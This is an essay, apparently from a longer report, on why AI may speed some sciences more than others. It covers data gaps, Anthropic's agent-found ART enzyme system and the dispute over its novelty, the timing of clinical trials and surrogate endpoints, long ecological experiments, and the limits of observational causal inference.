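Laboratories often record their failures, but not in a form that a model can use. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Airalogy*, describe a drug-screening experiment in which one researcher writes out the compound, the dose and the percentage by which it slowed cell growth. Another writes only "C: HeLa, D: Compound A, I: 45". A reader might take "I" to mean the initial number of cells instead of inhibition, and the dose is missing. Only about 8% of research papers use AI methods, which Yang and colleagues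 blame on a lack of good data. They also built a platform for standardising laboratory records, so they have some interest in emphasising the problem.

Ecologists have a different gap in their data. Many records of where species live are sightings, which people report from the places they visit. Suppose a wildflower is equally common throughout a valley, but visitors search 90% of the ground near the roads and only 10% of the rest. The records will be nine times as dense near the roads, and a model trained on them may wrongly predict that the flower is more common there. An area with no records may have no flowers, or nobody may have looked. Ecologists can correct for this if they know where people searched, but casual sightings rarely include that information.

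The two gaps also differ in how completely money could fill them. At the hypothetical price of $500 per test, a chemist could run 10,000 reactions that nobody had published for $5 million. An ecologist can pay people to survey the far side of the valley this summer, but nobody can now count the wolves that lived there in 1985.

Some problems with data are much easier to fix, because the data already exist but are hard to retrieve reliably. Anthropic's *Agents in biology* describes a test in which AI agents had to retrieve genetic sequences from a large public database of viruses. Even the strongest models were too unreliable to use for building a dataset. When the researchers gave the agents a simple program that always retrieved the data in the same way, accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

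### Where the breakthroughs cluster

According to Stanford HAI, AI's clearest breakthroughs so far tend to come from fields with "strong existing data infrastructure", such as structural biology, physics, chemistry and materials science, rather than from those with the most sophisticated mathematical or physics-based models. A field with good data and a mediocre theory may therefore be easier for AI than one with an excellent theory and little data.

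The pattern depends on a judgement about which breakthroughs are clearest, and it could have other causes. A large archive also lets researchers test a model by hiding part of the data and checking whether the model predicts it. Protein researchers had both the archive and the contest, so we can't tell from their success how much each contributed.

A field's breakthroughs also don't depend only on how much it uses AI. In 2025, AI-related work made up 8.8% of publications in Earth science, the highest share that Stanford HAI reports, and 5.8% in the physical sciences, the lowest. Yet Stanford HAI lists physics, chemistry and materials science among the fields with clear breakthroughs.

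Large datasets are also not enough by themselves. Astronomers released a 100-terabyte training dataset in 2025, but the leading models in the report still scored below 20% at reproducing whole astrophysics papers. How well a model uses the data can evidently matter more than its size. In molecular biology, some small models did better than much larger ones. One genomics model with 200 million parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training, outperformed a model with 40 billion.

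Stanford HAI also finds that, in many fields, AI can propose more than scientists can feasibly test. A discovery that Anthropic announced in 2026 showed this gap unusually clearly.

### The CRISPR-like enzyme system

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic published *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, the first result from its new biology laboratory. Bacteria use CRISPR to defend against viruses. It includes a row of repeated DNA sequences, with pieces of viral DNA stored between the repeats that guide an enzyme to its target. Biologists first noticed CRISPR as an odd pattern of repeats and later turned it into a tool for editing genes. Anthropic wanted to know whether general AI models could find more such oddities systematically.

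*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins for new systems involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. For each task, one agent planned and did the work and a second reviewed it. Agents could also open new tasks. The search ran for 21.5 hours over 949 agent sessions, with no human input after the initial brief.

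The agents found about 200,000 groups of the enzymes and scored 3,564 families of proteins that might work alongside them. They sent 19 reports to the human scientists. One agent was reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme when it noted a repeating pattern it could see "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before filing a report.

The system, which Anthropic named ART, occurs in viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of a reverse transcriptase, a neighbouring gene and a row of 3 to 21 evenly spaced repeats. Biologists already knew of the enzyme, so the new parts were the repeats and the neighbouring gene. Only a few known systems combine these features, and all of them can cut, copy or paste DNA.

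Anthropic's scientists then began laboratory tests. They found that the repeats produce distinct short RNA molecules. In published data from one virus, these made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection, which suggests that they have a function. But the scientists had not shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on these RNAs, and nobody had shown that the system can edit a gene. The system's function was still unknown in early October, and it was still listed as unknown in the announcement's summary after Anthropic updated the page on October 28.

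Biologists disagreed about how much the search had achieved. The CRISPR pioneer Feng Zhang called the work "genuinely intriguing", according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). Others thought the company had overstated the achievement. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) describes a widely shared post in which a biologist argued that finding a strange group of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what they do.

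The agents made the formula's *g* very small, since they needed less than a day of computing to produce 19 candidates for people to examine. For the claim that the pattern exists, *t* is small too, because anyone with the DNA sequence can look for the repeats. But for the claim that ART is a useful new way to edit genes, *t* includes growing the viruses, purifying the enzyme, and finding out what it does to DNA and RNA.

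The history of DRT3, another system built around reverse transcriptases, suggests how long that can take. According to *Protein-directed nucleotide selection in the DRT3 defense system*, researchers found DRT3 in a survey of computer-predicted bacterial defences and showed that it protects bacteria from viruses. Its mechanism remained unresolved for several years, partly because the DNA it produced didn't fit the usual chemistry of such enzymes. A team at Stanford then worked out its structure and chemistry in detail. AI might shorten such work by suggesting better experiments, but somebody would still have to run them.

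The search may have required more than 21.5 hours of computing. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished work had already described the same pattern. "It is essentially the same finding," he told CNN. He had used Claude extensively during his doctorate and kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems in a private Claude account. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) also reports that his team had been sharing its research with the model.

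Anthropic denies that it learned from his conversations. Mestre does not accuse the company of deliberately taking his work, and says he couldn't prove that it did. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on much more human direction and earlier knowledge than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Four of the six scientists who wrote the paper are senior molecular biologists, as Recul notes, so expert guidance was available. Because Mestre's work is unpublished, outsiders cannot yet compare the two findings.

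If Mestre is right about the human direction, producing this candidate also took some of those experts' time and knowledge. If the agents found the pattern independently, they did in a day what had been part of a doctorate. Finding out what ART does costs the same in either case.

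## Experiments that take a fixed amount of time

Working out what a new enzyme does takes time, and more money shortens only some of the delays. A laboratory can buy a second instrument to halve a queue, and a drug company can recruit patients at more hospitals to enrol them faster. But if a drug takes three years to slow a disease, a trial needs at least three years to detect that effect, however much the company spends.

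It isn't always obvious which delays are fixed. Cloning a piece of DNA and putting it into cells takes up to a week, according to McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress*, partly because scientists copy the DNA inside *E. coli* bacteria, which divide about every 20 minutes at best. The biologist only wants the DNA, so any faster way of making it will do. A salt-marsh bacterium, *Vibrio natriegens*, doubles every 9.4 minutes, and McCarty suggests that scientists might find ways to clone genes without using organisms at all. But someone studying how human cells change over several generations has to wait for the cells to divide, which happens about once a day, because that slow growth is part of what they are studying.

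Even an AI that ran a whole stroke trial without human help would have to wait for the result, and so would developers who wanted to train it on that result.

### How many strokes a trial needs

In a trial of a drug against strokes, most of the information comes from the patients who have strokes. A trial with 5,000 patients and three strokes can't show much about the drug. Researchers therefore plan such a trial around the number of events they need to see. David Schoenfeld published the standard formula in 1983, and Oncostat's *Sample Size computation methods for survival endpoints* gives the derivation. For a trial that divides patients equally between a drug and a comparison treatment, the required number of events is

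4(z_a + z_b)² / (ln HR)².

Here ln is the natural logarithm and HR is the hazard ratio, the rate of strokes in the drug group divided by the rate in the comparison group. A hazard ratio of 0.75 means the drug cuts the rate of strokes by a quarter. The term z_a limits false alarms. It is 1.96 under the usual standard, which allows a useless drug a 5% chance of appearing to make a difference. The term z_b depends on the trial's power, its chance of detecting an effect of the assumed size if the effect is real. For 80% power, z_b is 0.84.

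For a drug that prevents a quarter of strokes, the top of the formula is 4 × 2.8², or about 31.4. The logarithm of 0.75 is −0.288, and its square is 0.083. Dividing 31.4 by 0.083 gives about 380 strokes across both groups.

The waiting time then depends on how many patients join and how often they have strokes. The table assumes that everyone joins on the first day, and it ignores the small fall in the number being followed as patients have strokes or leave.

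| Effect of the drug | Strokes needed | 5,000 patients, 5% have a stroke each year | 5,000 patients, 1% a year | 50,000 patients, 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents a quarter of strokes | 380 | 1.5 years | 7.6 years | 9 months |
| Prevents half of strokes | 66 | 3 months | 1.3 years | 7 weeks |

So a company with enough money can shorten a trial of a rare outcome by recruiting more people. A more effective drug also shortens the trial. If a drug prevents half of strokes instead of a quarter, the number of strokes the trial needs to record falls by more than four fifths.

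But the formula assumes that the drug works equally well throughout the trial. Suppose it prevents strokes by slowly repairing arteries and has no effect for the first two years. The trial with 50,000 patients would reach 380 strokes in nine months, split about evenly between the two groups, and the drug would look useless. With a million patients, the researchers would reach the same wrong answer within weeks. They have to continue past the second year however many people they recruit, and for at least five years if they want to rule out a side effect that takes that long to appear.

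### Surrogate endpoints and the CAST trial

Researchers can avoid much of this waiting if they find a *surrogate endpoint*, a quick measurement used in place of the slow outcome. Blood pressure responds to a drug within weeks, while the strokes that high blood pressure helps cause may be years away. AI could make surrogates more common, for example by searching old trial records for early changes in the blood that predicted who later became ill. If these surrogates were reliable, a trial that now takes eight years might take a few months.

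The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) showed that a plausible surrogate can fail badly. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats. According to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010), the investigators hypothesized that suppressing these beats would reduce deaths.

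The investigators recruited 2,309 patients and first looked for a drug, out of three, that suppressed each patient's extra beats. They found one for 1,727 patients, and only these patients were randomly assigned to receive their drug or a placebo. The surrogate had therefore already improved in everyone who entered the main part of the trial. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo, so the drugs had multiplied the death rate by about two and a half (*Preliminary report*, 1989).

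The investigators stopped using both drugs. *Mortality and morbidity in patients receiving encainide, flecainide, or placebo* (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. The mechanism behind the extra deaths was still unknown. The investigators continued with the third drug, moricizine, but ended that trial early too. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial: first CAST ... then CAST-II* reports an excess of cardiac deaths in the first two weeks of treatment.

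The extra heartbeats predicted death and the drugs suppressed them, but these facts were a poor guide to whether patients would live. An AI that searched millions of molecules for the one that best suppressed extra heartbeats could have had the same problem on a larger scale. Such a target would be a substitute score in Ding and colleagues' ranking of checks, which means a system can satisfy it without being right.

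CAST also suggests that measuring deaths doesn't always take long, since large harms appear quickly, as large benefits do. By the formula, detecting a 2.5-fold difference in deaths takes fewer than 40 deaths, and the investigators had their answer within a couple of years of starting.

Many surrogates are good enough to use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts short-term surrogates in roughly 92% of approvals for blood cancers and about half of those for solid tumours, according to Teslo in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*. But showing that a surrogate works requires trials long enough to measure both the surrogate and the outcome. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to have bone density accepted as a surrogate for fractures in osteoporosis. Most of the obstacles were institutional, such as data scattered among companies, so AI with pooled records from finished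 trials might do this much faster. The surrogate could still fail to predict the outcome for a drug that acts in a new way, as happened with the heart drugs.

### A drug that AI designed

Clinical development of an innovative drug takes a median of 8.3 years, and the whole path from research to approval takes 12 to 15, according to OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow’s Cures* (2026). The average trial length rose from 83.1 months in 2008–2013 to 89.8 months in 2014–2018, even though FDA reviews have become much faster. OpenAI cites an estimate that AI could cut the clinical phase by more than 20% by improving trial design and finding suitable patients faster. A 20% cut would reduce the median to about 6.6 years.

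Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico used AI to choose the protein that the drug acts on and to design the molecule. OpenAI reports that choosing the protein and producing a candidate for testing took 18 months. In a small trial, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, according to Insilico Medicine (2026).

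In September 2026 the company announced that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before a drug can be approved. The trial is planned for 320 patients, who each take either the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. According to Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, the company expects to enrol the last patient in November 2028 and have first results in December 2029, with approval possible in September 2030.

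Recruitment takes about 26 of the 39 months between the first dose and the first results, and the last patient's treatment takes 12. If all 320 patients could start on the same day, the trial would take little more than a year. Money and better software could therefore remove up to two thirds of the wait by speeding up recruitment, but they would not shorten the year of treatment. Even recruitment may be hard to speed up, because the disease is uncommon and the company already expects to need about 50 hospitals and clinics.

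Insilico identified the protein at the end of 2019, so on the company's schedule the drug will have taken nearly 11 years, instead of the usual 12 to 15. Its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, said that the company's record for reaching a candidate was 9 to 18 months, but that afterwards "you're moving with the speed of traffic".

### Twenty years of grass

Medical researchers usually know roughly how long they need to wait for a result, but ecologists often don't. At Cedar Creek in Minnesota, ecologists grew grasses for 20 years in air with extra carbon dioxide, and the result reversed after about 12 years.

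The experiment compared C3 and C4 grasses, which capture carbon differently. C3 grasses, like most plants, use an enzyme that sometimes takes up oxygen by mistake, which wastes some of the carbon they have captured. More carbon dioxide in the air reduces this waste, so C3 grasses should grow faster. C4 grasses already concentrate carbon dioxide around the enzyme, so they should gain little. Short experiments had supported this theory so well that Reich, Hobbie and colleagues, in *Unexpected reversal of C3 versus C4 grass response to elevated CO2*, called it about as close to "accepted fact" as ecology gets.

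Reich and colleagues grew the grasses in 88 outdoor plots, some with normal air and the others with an extra 180 parts per million of carbon dioxide. They measured the plants above and below ground every year.

| Effect of extra carbon dioxide on plant mass | 1998–2009 | 2010–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| C3 grasses | +20% | −2% |
| C4 grasses | +1% | +24% |

For 12 years the theory looked right. Over the next eight, the C4 grasses gained and the C3 grasses didn't.

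More plots would not have revealed the reversal sooner. With 88,000 plots, ecologists who stopped in 2009 would have measured very precisely an effect that was about to disappear. A quicker measurement would not have helped either. Reich and colleagues also tracked photosynthesis in the leaves, where the theory says the difference arises, and found no matching reversal there.

Changes in the soil partly explain the reversal. Under extra carbon dioxide, microbes gradually released more nitrogen, which plants need to grow, in the C4 plots and less in the C3 plots. Why the soil changed was still unknown. Wolf and Ziska, who criticized the study, argued that the local soil and the choice of species could explain the reversal. In their *Response to comment on "Unexpected reversal of C3 versus C4 grass response"* (2018), Reich and colleagues agreed that this fitted their interpretation, but denied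 that it made the result irrelevant to the general theory. Grasslands elsewhere may well behave differently, and finding out could take another experiment of the same length.

Another experiment, which combined extra carbon dioxide with warming, reversed in the opposite direction. After three years the C4 grasses were unexpectedly doing better, but by the sixth year the C3 grasses had overtaken them, as theory predicted. Anyone who stopped this experiment at year three, or the previous one at year twelve, would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

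These reversals are a problem for AI that learns from published research. Reich and colleagues describe one influential review in which most of the plants had grown in pots for less than a year, and another in which most field studies had lasted three years or less. A model trained on this literature would learn the short-term answer, and little in its training data would contradict it. Many computer models of the Earth's climate and vegetation already build in the same assumption.

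### Weather forecasts and climate projections

Forecasters find out within days whether they were right about a storm, and AI has improved quickly at predicting storms. Google DeepMind's model now makes three-day hurricane forecasts about as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts, AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), Michael Lowry found that through early September the model had predicted the paths of the season's storms better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days.

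Climate scientists study many of the same physical processes as weather forecasters, but they have to wait much longer to learn how accurate their predictions were. Someone who issues a five-day forecast every day gets 365 results a year, while someone who projects the average temperature of the 2050s gets one result, in about three decades.

AI can make the projection itself much faster. Samudra, an AI model of the ocean, can simulate 1,000 years of climate in a day, compared with 12 years a day for earlier models, according to *How AI is Transforming Scientific Discovery While Keeping Humans at the Center* (Lynch, 2026). At that speed, simulating the next 50 years takes little more than an hour, so scientists can try many different levels of carbon dioxide. But Samudra was trained on the output of older simulations, so it can reproduce their mistakes, and running it more times doesn't let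 scientists check its projections against the real ocean any sooner.

Climate scientists can test a model without waiting for the 2050s by checking how well it reproduces the past century or the effects of a volcanic eruption. These tests can expose a bad model, but they are weaker evidence that a model is good, because its developers already knew what had happened and the coming decades will have more carbon dioxide than any period in the measurements. Projections from the 1990s are old enough to check, but they came from models that scientists have since replaced.

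### Amodei's marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks that AI will greatly accelerate biology despite such delays. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he applies an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring another pilot doesn't help if it has run out of planes. Amodei asks how much additional intelligence would help with a given task, which he calls the "marginal returns to intelligence", and what limits progress once intelligence is plentiful.

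Amodei's list of limits includes the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own pace. Some questions lack data, as in particle physics, where theorists have too few measurements to choose between their many ideas. Some systems are chaotic, so even an enormous increase in computing power lets us predict them only slightly further ahead. Legal rules and people's habits slow other things down, and the laws of physics are absolute. Amodei expects that intelligence will make it possible to get around many of these limits over time, for instance by inventing a test in cells that replaces one in animals.

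He then imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He predicts that they would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years.

Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or changing living things, drives more than half of progress in biology. He thinks more intelligence would produce at least ten times as many of these discoveries. A small number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many could also have come earlier. For example, biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.

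Many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue them at the same time. Suppose a cure takes four rounds of experiments, each lasting a year and building on the last. However intelligent the AI is, the cure will take at least four years unless some rounds become unnecessary. But a hundred such cures could all be ready in the same four years. This is why Amodei finds it conceivable that AI could produce even 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but is very sceptical that it could produce 100 years of progress in one year.

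Amodei blames much of the slowness of clinical trials on drugs that barely work. Researchers need huge studies to measure a small benefit and weigh it against side effects. Approval is faster when something works well, as with the COVID vaccines, which took nine months. He expects better drugs to take about a year.

### Better drugs and faster trials

Ruxandra Teslo, a genomics researcher who campaigns for more efficient trials, replied in 2026 after Amodei repeated the one-year figure in an interview. Teslo argues that he confuses a drug's chance of success with the time a trial takes. AI might raise the chance of success without shortening the trial, because researchers still have to recruit patients, treat them and wait for outcomes.

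Osteoporosis is a good test because its researchers already have something close to what Amodei hopes AI will provide. Rats whose ovaries have been removed lose bone much as women do after menopause, and drugs that work in these rats usually work in people. As a result, 83.7% of Phase 3 trials for osteoporosis succeed, compared with about 57.8% for all diseases. Yet the trials are among the slowest and most expensive in medicine. Fractures are uncommon even in people with weak bones, so a typical trial follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion. Only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

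The delays also affect which drugs companies try to develop. Teslo cites research on cancer drugs which estimated that bringing a treatment to market one year sooner raises investment in research by 7% to 23%. If AI makes promising candidates easy to find for every disease, companies may mostly test those for diseases whose outcomes appear quickly. AI also needs data from people to predict what a drug will do in them, and those data come largely from the same slow trials.

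The best reply to Teslo is that a better drug may also have a larger effect. A success rate is the chance that a drug works at all, whereas the event formula depends on how well it works. If a new osteoporosis drug prevented half of fractures instead of a quarter, researchers would need to observe about a sixth as many fractures. A five-year trial with the same number of patients would then take about ten months, if the drug worked from the start. Teslo acknowledges in a footnote that researchers can stop a trial early when the benefit is overwhelming, but does not consider this a general solution.

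This reply works well for diseases that have no good treatment. It is weaker where good drugs exist, because patients in the comparison group usually take one of them. Suppose the best existing drug has halved the fracture rate. The next trial will then record fractures half as fast, and its drug will have to be much better than an already good one to have the same hazard ratio. As AI improves the treatments for a disease, confirming further improvements may therefore take longer.

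Amodei's point about running many projects at once is harder to answer. Even if every trial took five years, a thousand trials of excellent drugs could finish together, and medicine would advance more in those five years than it usually does in decades. Hospitals would need enough patients and staff for so many trials, but money can ease that limit. His forecast seems most plausible for infections and aggressive cancers, where outcomes come quickly. For diseases that develop over decades, AI might find most of the treatments within his 5 to 10 years, but doctors might wait much longer to learn which ones work.

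In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei suggested that AI simulation may soon replace many of the slow experiments in clinical development. Cremieux, in *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, quotes this passage as evidence that Amodei doesn't understand basic biology. That is unfair to someone who worked as a biologist, but simulating a patient is certainly difficult. In 2024, McCarty wrote that biologists couldn't reliably predict whether a single plant gene would produce a working protein in *E. coli*. AI has improved a great deal since then and can now design whole viruses that kill bacteria, but biologists could test those viruses quickly in the laboratory. A simulation of a drug's effects on the heart over 20 years would have the same problem as a climate projection, because someone would have to compare it with 20 years of data from real patients before doctors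 could rely on it.

Aging is the extreme case. Amodei's list of what AI might achieve in the 5 to 10 years includes doubling the human lifespan to about 150. He thinks this would probably require reliable biological markers of aging, so that researchers could judge a treatment without waiting for people to die. Insilico already uses "aging clocks", which estimate a person's biological age from molecules in the body, to help choose drug targets. Because of CAST, researchers would have good reason to check that people whose clocks slowed down also lived longer. Amodei acknowledges in a footnote that AI might double the human lifespan within that period without anyone knowing it yet.

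## Sciences that cannot run controlled experiments

In observational sciences, more money and time may not be enough to answer a question, because two different explanations can fit all the available data equally well. Astronomers cannot remove a black hole from a galaxy, and palaeontologists cannot rerun an extinction. Epidemiologists, who study the causes of disease in populations, could not ethically assign people to smoke for 30 years. A drug trial or a field experiment can take decades, but the researchers decide which patients get the drug and which plots get extra carbon dioxide.

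### Two explanations for the same data

Suppose half of a population has a high level of some vitamin in the blood (X), and researchers record who is in good health ten years later (Y). Of the people with a high level, 80% are healthy, compared with 20% of everyone else.

The vitamin may cause good health, but suppose it does nothing and half the population is wealthy. Of the wealthy, 90% have a high vitamin level because they eat better, and 87.5% are healthy whatever their level. Of everyone else, 10% have a high level and 12.5% are healthy, again whatever their level. Out of 10,000 people with a high level, 9,000 are then wealthy, of whom 7,875 are healthy, and 1,000 are not wealthy, of whom 125 are healthy. That makes 8,000 healthy people, or 80%. The same arithmetic gives 20% for people with a low level.

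| | The vitamin causes good health | Wealth causes both |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, among people with a high level | 80% | 80% |
| Healthy, among people with a low level | 20% | 20% |
| Healthy, if everyone's level became high | 80% | 50% |
| Healthy, if everyone's level became low | 20% | 50% |

The first two rows describe what researchers can observe, and the last two describe what they want to know. A billion more records would only make the estimates of the 80% and the 20% more precise. A more intelligent analyst, human or AI, would not help either, because any method that uses only these two variables receives the same data in both cases. The method must therefore give the same answer in both, and that answer will be wrong in at least one.

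An AI that knows only a person's vitamin level can predict with 80% accuracy whether that person will be healthy, whichever explanation is true.

Intelligence can still help by suggesting what else to measure. If researchers also knew who was wealthy, they could compare wealthy people with high and low vitamin levels. If only the vitamin affects health, 80% of those with high levels and 20% of those with low levels will be healthy. If only wealth does, 87.5% of both groups will be. Epidemiologists make many such comparisons, by matching similar people or adjusting statistically for their differences. Guidance from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, *Inclusion of nonrandomized studies of interventions in systematic reviews of interventions*, warns that these methods assume researchers know every such hidden cause and have measured it properly.

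Doctors learned from hormone therapy how badly that assumption can fail. By the 1990s, observational studies suggested that women who took hormones after menopause had roughly 40% less heart disease, and many doctors prescribed hormones partly to protect the heart. The Women's Health Initiative then randomly assigned 16,608 women to oestrogen plus progestin or a placebo. The investigators stopped the trial early, in 2002, and first reported about 29% more coronary heart disease in the hormone group. In the earlier studies, women who chose hormones tended to be wealthier and healthier already. Many of those studies had also followed women who were already taking hormones, so they missed some of the harm that occurred soon after women started.

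### Natural experiments and genetic instruments

Sometimes chance circumstances divide people into groups roughly as random assignment would. In London in the early 1850s, two companies piped water to houses in many of the same streets. Only one had moved its intake upstream, away from the city's sewage. During the cholera epidemic of 1854, the physician John Snow found 315 deaths per 10,000 houses that used the dirtier water and 37 per 10,000 that used the cleaner water.

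Snow's comparison assumes that the two sets of households were otherwise alike. That was plausible, since neighbours often had different suppliers for no particular reason, but the death counts could not confirm it, so Snow had to know how the companies had laid their pipes.

Genes provide a similar opportunity. Parents pass on one of their two copies of each gene more or less at random, so people with a particular variant should resemble everyone else in wealth and habits. Suppose that 60% of people with the variant have the high vitamin level, compared with 40% of people without it. If the vitamin causes good health, raising the share of people who are healthy from 20% to 80%, then 56% of people with the variant will be healthy and 44% of people without it. Dividing this 12-point difference in health by the 20-point difference in vitamin levels gives 0.6, or 60 percentage points, which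 is the vitamin's true effect. If wealth is the real cause, half of each group will be healthy and the estimated effect will be zero.

Researchers call a variant used in this way an instrument. In a well-known example from 2012, Benjamin Voight and colleagues used a variant that raises HDL, the "good" cholesterol, to test whether HDL prevents heart attacks. People with more HDL have fewer heart attacks, and that association implied that the variant would lower the risk by about 13%, but the study found no reduction. Drugs that raise HDL have mostly disappointed in trials too.

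Mendelian randomization depends on the genetic variant affecting the outcome only through the suspected cause. If a variant raised the level of a vitamin and also strengthened the heart, the vitamin could appear to protect the heart when it didn't. The variant must also be unrelated to ancestry or anything else that affects health. Biologists can find evidence against these assumptions, but they can't prove them from the data alone.

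An AI's most valuable contributions to epidemiology might include searching millions of health records and genomes for accidents and genetic variants that nobody has thought of using as natural experiments. It would still have to justify using each one with knowledge of how the accident happened or what the gene does.

### Emulating trials with insurance records

Epidemiologists can also design the trial they would like to run, then look for patients whose ordinary treatment happened to follow that design. RCT-DUPLICATE, a Harvard-based project, tested how well this works by applying it to trials that other researchers had finished or would soon finish. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports the results for 32 drug trials.

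For each trial, the team defined the patients, the two treatments, the outcome and the follow-up using information available in three American insurance databases. They selected people who had just started one of the two drugs. They used more than 100 characteristics to estimate each person's probability of receiving one drug instead of the other, and matched people whose probabilities were almost equal. They registered each plan publicly before comparing any outcomes.

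| | All 32 trials | 16 closer emulations | 16 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between trial and database results | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Full or partial agreement on statistical significance | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Database estimate within the trial's margin of error | 66% | 88% | 50% |

The matching clearly helped in some cases. LEADER, a trial of a diabetes drug, found that the drug cut the rate of serious heart problems by 13%. In the insurance records, the estimated reduction was 43% before matching and 18% after.

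In other cases the two methods contradicted each other. IMPACT, a trial of inhalers for chronic lung disease, found a 15% lower rate of flare-ups with one treatment, while the database study found a 13% higher rate. The trial required patients to stop their existing medication when they joined. Stopping can itself cause flare-ups, and ordinary patients don't usually do it, so the two studies may have measured different effects. Wang and Schneeweiss conclude that it is hard to tell apart the effects of such design differences, hidden causes and chance.

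The project's results are probably better than a typical emulation would achieve, because the team chose trials that looked feasible to copy. The team also divided the emulations into closer and less close ones after seeing the results, although it used criteria based on design. For two of the trials, the team produced its estimates before the trial results were public, and both estimates agreed with the results. One of those tests was weak, because the trial's margin of error ran from a 41% reduction in risk to almost a threefold increase, and nearly any estimate would have agreed with it.

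A broader review, *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), supports the general pattern. It covers 106 pairs of emulations and trials, including those from RCT-DUPLICATE. The correlation between emulation and trial results was 0.58 overall and 0.83 for the 62 emulations that copied their trials more closely. Observational drug studies in general, most of which don't copy a specific trial, also come close to tr results on average, but individual studies are unreliable. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, which combines 29 earlier reviews, found that observational and trial results differed significantly and pointed in opposite directions in 17.6% of comparisons.

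These studies suggest a large opportunity for automation. The records already exist, the analysis is done in software, and an AI could emulate thousands of trials in the time a team now takes for one. Researchers can also check for many of the warning signs in advance, such as a treatment that starts in hospital, where insurance records don't show which drugs patients take. For drugs already in use, AI might answer many questions this way without waiting for a new trial. But insurance databases have no records of patients taking a drug that hasn't been sold yet, so a company with a new molecule would still need to run a trial.

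### The same data and 174 teams

Researchers can reach different answers even when they agree on the data and the question. In *Same data, different analysts*, Gould, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recruited 246 analysts in 174 teams and gave each team one of two unpublished ecological datasets.

The first dataset came from an experiment with blue tits in an English wood. Ecologists had moved chicks between nests to make some broods larger and others smaller, then measured the chicks at 14 days old. Analysts had to estimate how much competition with siblings affects growth. The second dataset came from field surveys of 351 plots in Australia, which analysts used to estimate how grass cover affects the number of eucalyptus seedlings.

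Gould and colleagues converted the answers to a common scale based on correlation, on which zero means no relationship.

| | Blue tits | Eucalyptus |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates on the common scale | 131 | 79 |
| Range | −1.55 to 0.38 | −4.47 to 0.39 |
| Average | −0.35 | −0.09 |
| Clearly negative | 93 | 15 |
| Clearly positive | 2 | 11 |

Most of the blue tit analysts agreed that chicks grow less when they have more siblings, but they disagreed on how much less. No team concluded that having more siblings increases growth. About half of the eucalyptus teams found no relationship, 18 found a negative one, six found a positive one and eight found a mixture.

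Poor work explains some of the extreme estimates but not the general disagreement. The most extreme eucalyptus estimates came from analyses that used small parts of the data or reduced most of it to averages. But other researchers' ratings of the methods poorly predicted which estimates were far from the average. Keeping only teams with a self-described expert did not narrow the spread either.

Small choices in the analysis could change the estimates a great deal. The highest and lowest blue tit estimates came from the same analyst, who used the same explanatory variables for both the chicks' weight and the length of a leg bone. Two of those variables, the number of chicks in the nest just after the experiment and the number at day 14, were so closely related that the model could hardly separate their effects.

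Analysts agreed more about the direction of the effect in the experimental data than in the survey data, as one would expect if experiments leave less to the analyst's judgement. This isn't strong evidence, because there were only two datasets, and the experimental one, on blue tits, was also about ten times as large and probably had a stronger effect.

An AI agent that ran one reasonable analysis of the eucalyptus data would produce one of these answers, and a developer could not tell from the data whether to reward it. In Ding and colleagues' ladder of checks, an expert would make that judgement, and these experts disagreed. But an AI could also run thousands of reasonable analyses and report the whole range of answers, which few ecologists do because it takes a lot of work. The published literature would then reflect its uncertainty more accurately, even if the eucalyptus question stayed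 open.

### Traces of the past

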